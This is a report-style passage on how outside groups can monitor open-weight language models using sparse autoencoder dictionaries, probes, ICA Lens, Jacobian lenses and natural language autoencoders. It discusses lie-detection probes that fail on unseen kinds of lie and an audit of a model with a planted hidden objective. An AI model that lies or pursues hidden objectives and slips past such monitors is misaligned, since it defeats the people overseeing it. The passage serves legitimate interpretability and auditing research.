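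New training methods may reduce the hardware needed. Goodfire used less precise arithmetic and recalculated some intermediate results instead of keeping them in memory. Recalculating roughly halved memory use but made each training step 31% to 39% slower. In a comparison of 72 matched SAEs, the memory-saving methods barely worsened results on a standard benchmark. But a second test found higher reconstruction error on rare tokens with unusually large activations, which the benchmark results did not show. A group looking for rare faults would want to run both tests, although a large activation is not itself a fault.

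### Dictionaries that outsiders have already made

Several outside groups and individuals have already trained dictionaries for other organisations' models. They include He and colleagues, who made Llama Scope, as well as Goodfire, Arditi, Karvonen, the researcher Bartosz Cywiński and a small company called Light of Baldr. In *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger announced the company's SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma-4-31B.

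| Maker | Model | Layers | Width | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University (Llama Scope) | Llama 3.1 8B base | All 32, at four sites each | 32K and 128K | October 2024 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | Not in the announcement | January 2025 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | Not in the announcement | January 2025 |
| Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | Several, including 3, 7, 11, 15 and 23 | 131K | September 2025 |
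| Karvonen | Qwen3-8B | 18 | 65K | April 2026 |
| Karvonen | Qwen3-32B | 32 | 65K | May 2026 |
| Cywiński | Olmo 3 32B | 32 | 131K | May 2026 |
| Light of Baldr | Gemma-4-31B | All 60 | 43K | 2026 |

EleutherAI has also released dictionaries. A Hugging Face listing includes some for two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and many for the much smaller Pythia-160M and SmolLM2-135M.

Outsiders can be faster than developers. Arditi's dictionaries appeared a month after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, and Light of Baldr covered a Gemma 4 model for which Google's documentation listed nothing in August. Outsiders also cover models and kinds of tools that developers leave out. Qwen-Scope omits Qwen3.5-4B, but *REINS SAE* has a dictionary for each of the model's 32 layers. Hansen has linked to cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3, which Qwen-Scope does not include.

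The dictionaries' coverage is much stronger than the evidence of their quality. Kruger chose 50 features in each layer of Gemma-4-31B, or 3,000 out of about 2.6 million, and had Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o each label all of them. Only 35.8% of the labels held up on new examples. Kruger deserves credit for including this figure in the announcement, since many labels elsewhere have no score. But the announcement omits the amount of training text and the reconstruction error, so a monitor would have to measure how much of the model's activity these SAEs capture.

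The quality of the dictionaries by Arditi, Karvonen and Cywiński is also unclear. Their Neuronpedia pages give no reconstruction figures. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one of Arditi's features, but Neuronpedia shows no score for the label. Neuronpedia has feature pages for Karvonen's larger dictionary (under *qwen3-32b*) and Cywiński's (under *olmo-3-1125-32b*), but no live testing for either.

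Like a developer's dictionaries, these are limited by the purposes they were made for. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has SAEs for all 64 layers of a recent Qwen model, but its maker trained each one on 110 million tokens of programming text, to build a small helper model that speeds up the large one. An earlier version, trained on less code, did better on the model's reasoning text. The university group would have little reason to expect a good flattery feature in either version.

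#### How independent the makers are

Goodfire is a second supplier of SAEs for Meta's models, and it trained them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an average of 91 active features for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. It mentions tests of reconstruction and steering but gives no scores. It does not discuss filtering, so it is unclear whether Goodfire removed any features before the release.

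Goodfire has no obvious motive to protect Meta, but Anthropic took part in its $50 million funding round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. That investment matters little for an audit of Llama, but it would matter more if Goodfire supplied dictionaries for Claude.

A second supplier can also stop supporting its tools. In February 2026, Goodfire added a note to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Monitors who had downloaded the Llama dictionaries could keep using them, but those who relied on the API had to change their methods.

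*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, which Qwen-Scope left out. The researchers work at Alibaba, Qwen's developer, so the suite isn't independent. They used 14 Nvidia H20 chips and a public collection of educational web pages, so an outside group could probably repeat much of the work. They promised to release the code and weights "in the coming months", and it is unclear whether they have.

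Even then, the suite would only partly help the university group with its Qwen3-8B audit. The suite covers the residual stream at only layers 0 to 8 of the model's 36, and its training text contained no conversations. In Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions at layers 2 to 4 degraded the model's predictions much more than those at the layers just before them, and the damage gradually lessened in deeper layers. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, a third of the covered layers are among those where reconstructions do the most damage.

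Outsiders depend least on the developer when they study Olmo, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because Ai2 publishes the models' training data as well as their weights. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* used text from two of Ai2's public collections, and its maker published the code for recording activations and training the SAEs. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the work, or search the text for flattery to see whether a dictionary had a fair chance of learning it. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* offers other dictionaries for several layers of the 7B base model.

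### Doing without a dictionary

If the monitor can specify the fault to look for, a probe is the substitute for a dictionary that needs the fewest resources. Goyal and colleagues measured how an audit's success depends on access to the model, data and compute. They defined compute as the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, not as GPU-hours.

In their lie-detection test, a probe with 100 example conversations and one hidden layer averaged an AUROC of 0.92. With 3,000 examples but only the model's text and word probabilities, it scored 0.90. With both the hidden layer and 3,000 examples, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035. Anyone monitoring an open-weight model already has access to all its layers, so they would gain more from collecting examples than from building a bigger probe.

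Access matters less in some other audits. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, access to hidden layers barely helped. The difference can be estimated from the average predictions for each group, so the auditor mainly needs enough predictions. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together.

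The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Llama's probe scored 0.49 on lies in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give. Adding more examples of the original lies often made results on new kinds slightly worse. A probe trained on flattery about poems could miss flattery about business plans. A dictionary might help by suggesting what else to look for, but Goyal and colleagues did not include dictionaries in their comparison.

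#### Neurons and ICA Lens

A monitor who does not know which fault to look for could search the model's neurons. Everyone who downloads the weights gets the same neurons, so findings do not depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) instead looks for useful directions with independent component analysis, an older statistical method. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then searches for directions whose readings are as far as possible from a bell curve. The reason is that a direction for one concept should read near zero on most text and high on a little. One measure of this is kurtosis:

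$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (z - \bar{z})^4}{\left(\text{average of } (z - \bar{z})^2\right)^2}$$

Here $z$ is the reading on one token and $\bar{z}$ is its average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A direction that reads 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 1,000, so the search would favour it.

Liu and Han tested the ICA method on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-2B. Classifiers built on a few of its directions did about as well as those built on public SAE features, although the SAEs had far more features to choose from. Some directions closely matched an SAE feature but many did not, so the methods partly complement each other. For instance, an SAE feature might fire only on the word "bank", while an ICA direction might also respond to nearby words like "deposit", "check" and "cash".

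The university group could fit ICA Lens to Gemma 3 27B without training a large dictionary, and its project includes a tutorial for one layer of another 27-billion-parameter model. But the method would find at most 5,376 directions in a layer, one for each number in the activation, so a rare fault would probably share a direction with something else. Liu and Han do not present the method as a replacement for large SAEs.

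#### Reading activations as words

The Jacobian lens translates an activation into words from the model's vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. Here, it links a layer's activation to what the model produces later. In an example from Neuronpedia, a Qwen model had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens's top word was "spiders", even though the model had not written it.

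The lens has to be fitted to each model, but this doesn't require a dictionary. Neuronpedia offered lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and invited outsiders to contribute more. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* includes lenses for 24 stages of one model's training. A monitor could use such a series to look for when a concept first appeared. The lens is probably less useful for a concept that has no word of its own, such as praise that is slightly too generous.

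Natural language autoencoders go further by describing an activation in sentences. Anthropic trains one copy of the model to write the description and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which should favor useful descriptions.

Anthropic tested the autoencoders on the model with the hidden objective from its earlier auditing game. This time the auditor had no access to the training data, and Anthropic trained both the autoencoders and the SAEs on generic text. This setup is closer to an outside monitor's situation than the original game was. The auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. The result is discouraging for general-purpose dictionaries, though it comes from a single planted objective and from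 the company that invented the rival method.

The descriptions can be wrong. One referred to a "white jacket" that did not appear in the text. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means, instead of trusting single claims. The autoencoders are also expensive to train, and they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe.

Anthropic has released its code and trained describers for other companies' open models. Neuronpedia's Hugging Face page lists describers for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each as large as the model it describes. Someone who uses one to monitor Gemma relies on Anthropic, a competitor of Google, instead of on Google's dictionary. However, the describer started as a copy of Gemma, so the two might share a blind spot.

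Outsiders can also train natural language autoencoders. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports that an autoencoder for one layer explained 53% of the variance at the start of its final stage of training and about 78% after 800 steps. Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder's descriptions preserve the activation, not whether each claim in them is true.

### Sharing the work

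One group could record activations and let others train on them. Open Concept Steering, a community project, has published such a dataset for OLMo-2, an earlier Ai2 model. Sharing activations spares other groups from running the model, but at the scale of the Gemma example it would rarely save money. On the assumptions above, producing the activations for one middle layer costs about $375, while storing them costs about $1,700 a month. Downloading all 86 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take eight days. A shared store makes more sense for small samples, or for a public institute that can let several teams train on the same machines in the same month. All the teams would still depend on whoever chose the text used to produce the activations.

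#### Common formats and tests

Decode Research's SAELens already provides a common format for dictionaries. It loads Google's dictionaries and any SAE on Hugging Face trained with the library. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists Alibaba's dictionaries too, so a monitor can compare suppliers without writing new code for each, although the common format doesn't show which dictionaries are better. Decode relies on donors and volunteers to support this work.

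SAEBench, the standard benchmark that Goodfire used, partly fills this need. One of its tests measures how well a few features support 113 classification tasks. A group could run it on a developer's dictionary and an outsider's dictionary for the same layer. But a good score on known tasks does not show that a dictionary would reveal an unknown fault. A more informative test would be to plant faults in a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and compare how often investigators find them with each dictionary. This comparison is inferred from their experiment; they did not propose it. Public institutes could pay for such a test, although somebody would have to plant new faults for each model.

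#### Dividing up one model

Several teams have already worked on Qwen3-8B without much coordination. Karvonen covered layer 18, and *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* covers layer 24 with matching settings. Because Karvonen's settings were available, another researcher could extend the coverage with a comparable dictionary. The layer 24 dictionary was trained on about 100 million tokens and explained about 80% of the variance. Its labels scored 0.724 in a test of how well they identify texts that activate a feature.

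A planned version of this would make the Gemma 3 27B suite affordable for ordinary university departments. Suppose ten groups each train about six layers. Each group runs the model separately, which takes 300 GPU-hours, and uses about 290 more to train its SAEs. At the same rental price, this costs each group roughly $1,500 and takes about three days on a server with eight H100s. Running Gemma ten times instead of once raises the total from 3,200 GPU-hours to about 5,900, but nobody has to move or store petabytes of activations.

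The groups would need to agree on the text, width and L0 beforehand, and test each other's work to catch problems like the faulty layer 17. They could also cover fewer layers and train two SAEs with different seeds at each, which would show which features recur. Under either plan, someone would still need to maintain the suite after the students who trained it graduate.

#### Combining dictionaries

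Two teams could merge dictionaries for the same layer to cover more concepts, but they cannot simply add the reconstructions. Suppose both dictionaries have a feature for flattery along (0, 1), and the activation is (0, 3). Each dictionary reconstructs this correctly, but adding the reconstructions gives (0, 6), twice the correct value. Averaging them fixes this case but halves the contribution of any feature that only one dictionary has.

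For an open-ended search, the monitor can avoid the problem by reading the two lists of active features separately. Truly merging the dictionaries would require removing duplicates and then training the result a little more. McDougall and colleagues did something similar across layers. They initialized their multi-layer tools with features from SAEs for successive layers, and each time they chose a feature, they excluded its closest match in each later layer. They then trained the combined tool, starting with many active features and lowering the target number over 50,000 steps. Outsiders could try to adapt this method to dictionaries from different teams, though nobody has shown that it would work as well.

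#### Public computing power

Groups without suitable hardware could use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF runs large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely. It is well suited to applying a probe or an existing dictionary to those models.

Training a dictionary requires billions of tokens instead of a few thousand prompts. The 300 GPU-hours needed to run Gemma would be a modest grant of computing time, but it is unclear whether NDIF would accept such a request. A public service would also choose which models to run, so monitors would still depend on its choices.

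### What outsiders could ask of developers

The published proposals mostly concern access to models and conditions for audits, such as Goyal and colleagues' advice to specify access, data and compute together. It is an inference from the problems with current suites, not part of those proposals, that outsiders should also ask developers for the following:

| Request | Problem it would reduce | Who would pay | What it would leave |
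|---|---|---|---|
| Release dictionaries with the model | The months without one after a launch | The developer | The developer's control over coverage and training |
| Publish training code and text, with several seeds | Difficulty telling a chance omission from a deliberate one | The developer, mainly in staff time and legal checks | The cost to outsiders of repeating the work |
| Fund a second supplier | Reliance on one organisation's choices | Developers, foundations or governments | The risk that the supplier stops or becomes too close to its funder |

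A developer could release dictionaries alongside a new model without delaying the launch much, by training them on the base model while other staff do the chat training, then adjusting them to the final chat model. Google already adjusts its dictionaries this way. One SAE per layer would be enough for outsiders to start, and the developer could add more widths and sites later. But a simultaneous release might be rushed, so it should include reconstruction and label scores.

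Publishing the method takes fewer resources than producing more dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues already give many of Google's settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and how the sparsity penalty changes during training. Outsiders can copy those settings but not the training text. If legal limits prevent Google from sharing that text, it could train one extra dictionary per model on a public collection, so that outsiders could reproduce at least that one exactly.

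Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries trained with different random seeds, though only at the four main depths and for one combination of width and L0. Li's remark that no public release had a second seed seems to overlook these. A monitor can use them to check whether a feature recurs before relying on it. The check would be more useful if Google added seeds for the settings it recommends for behavioural traits.

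A second supplier of dictionaries would reduce dependence on a single developer the most. Two specialists and the computing for several modest suites might cost only around half a million dollars a year. The money should come from a common fund that no single developer controls, to reduce the pressure on the supplier to be lenient. The supplier would also need each new model's weights a few weeks before launch, or outsiders would still have to wait for dictionaries after the model is released.
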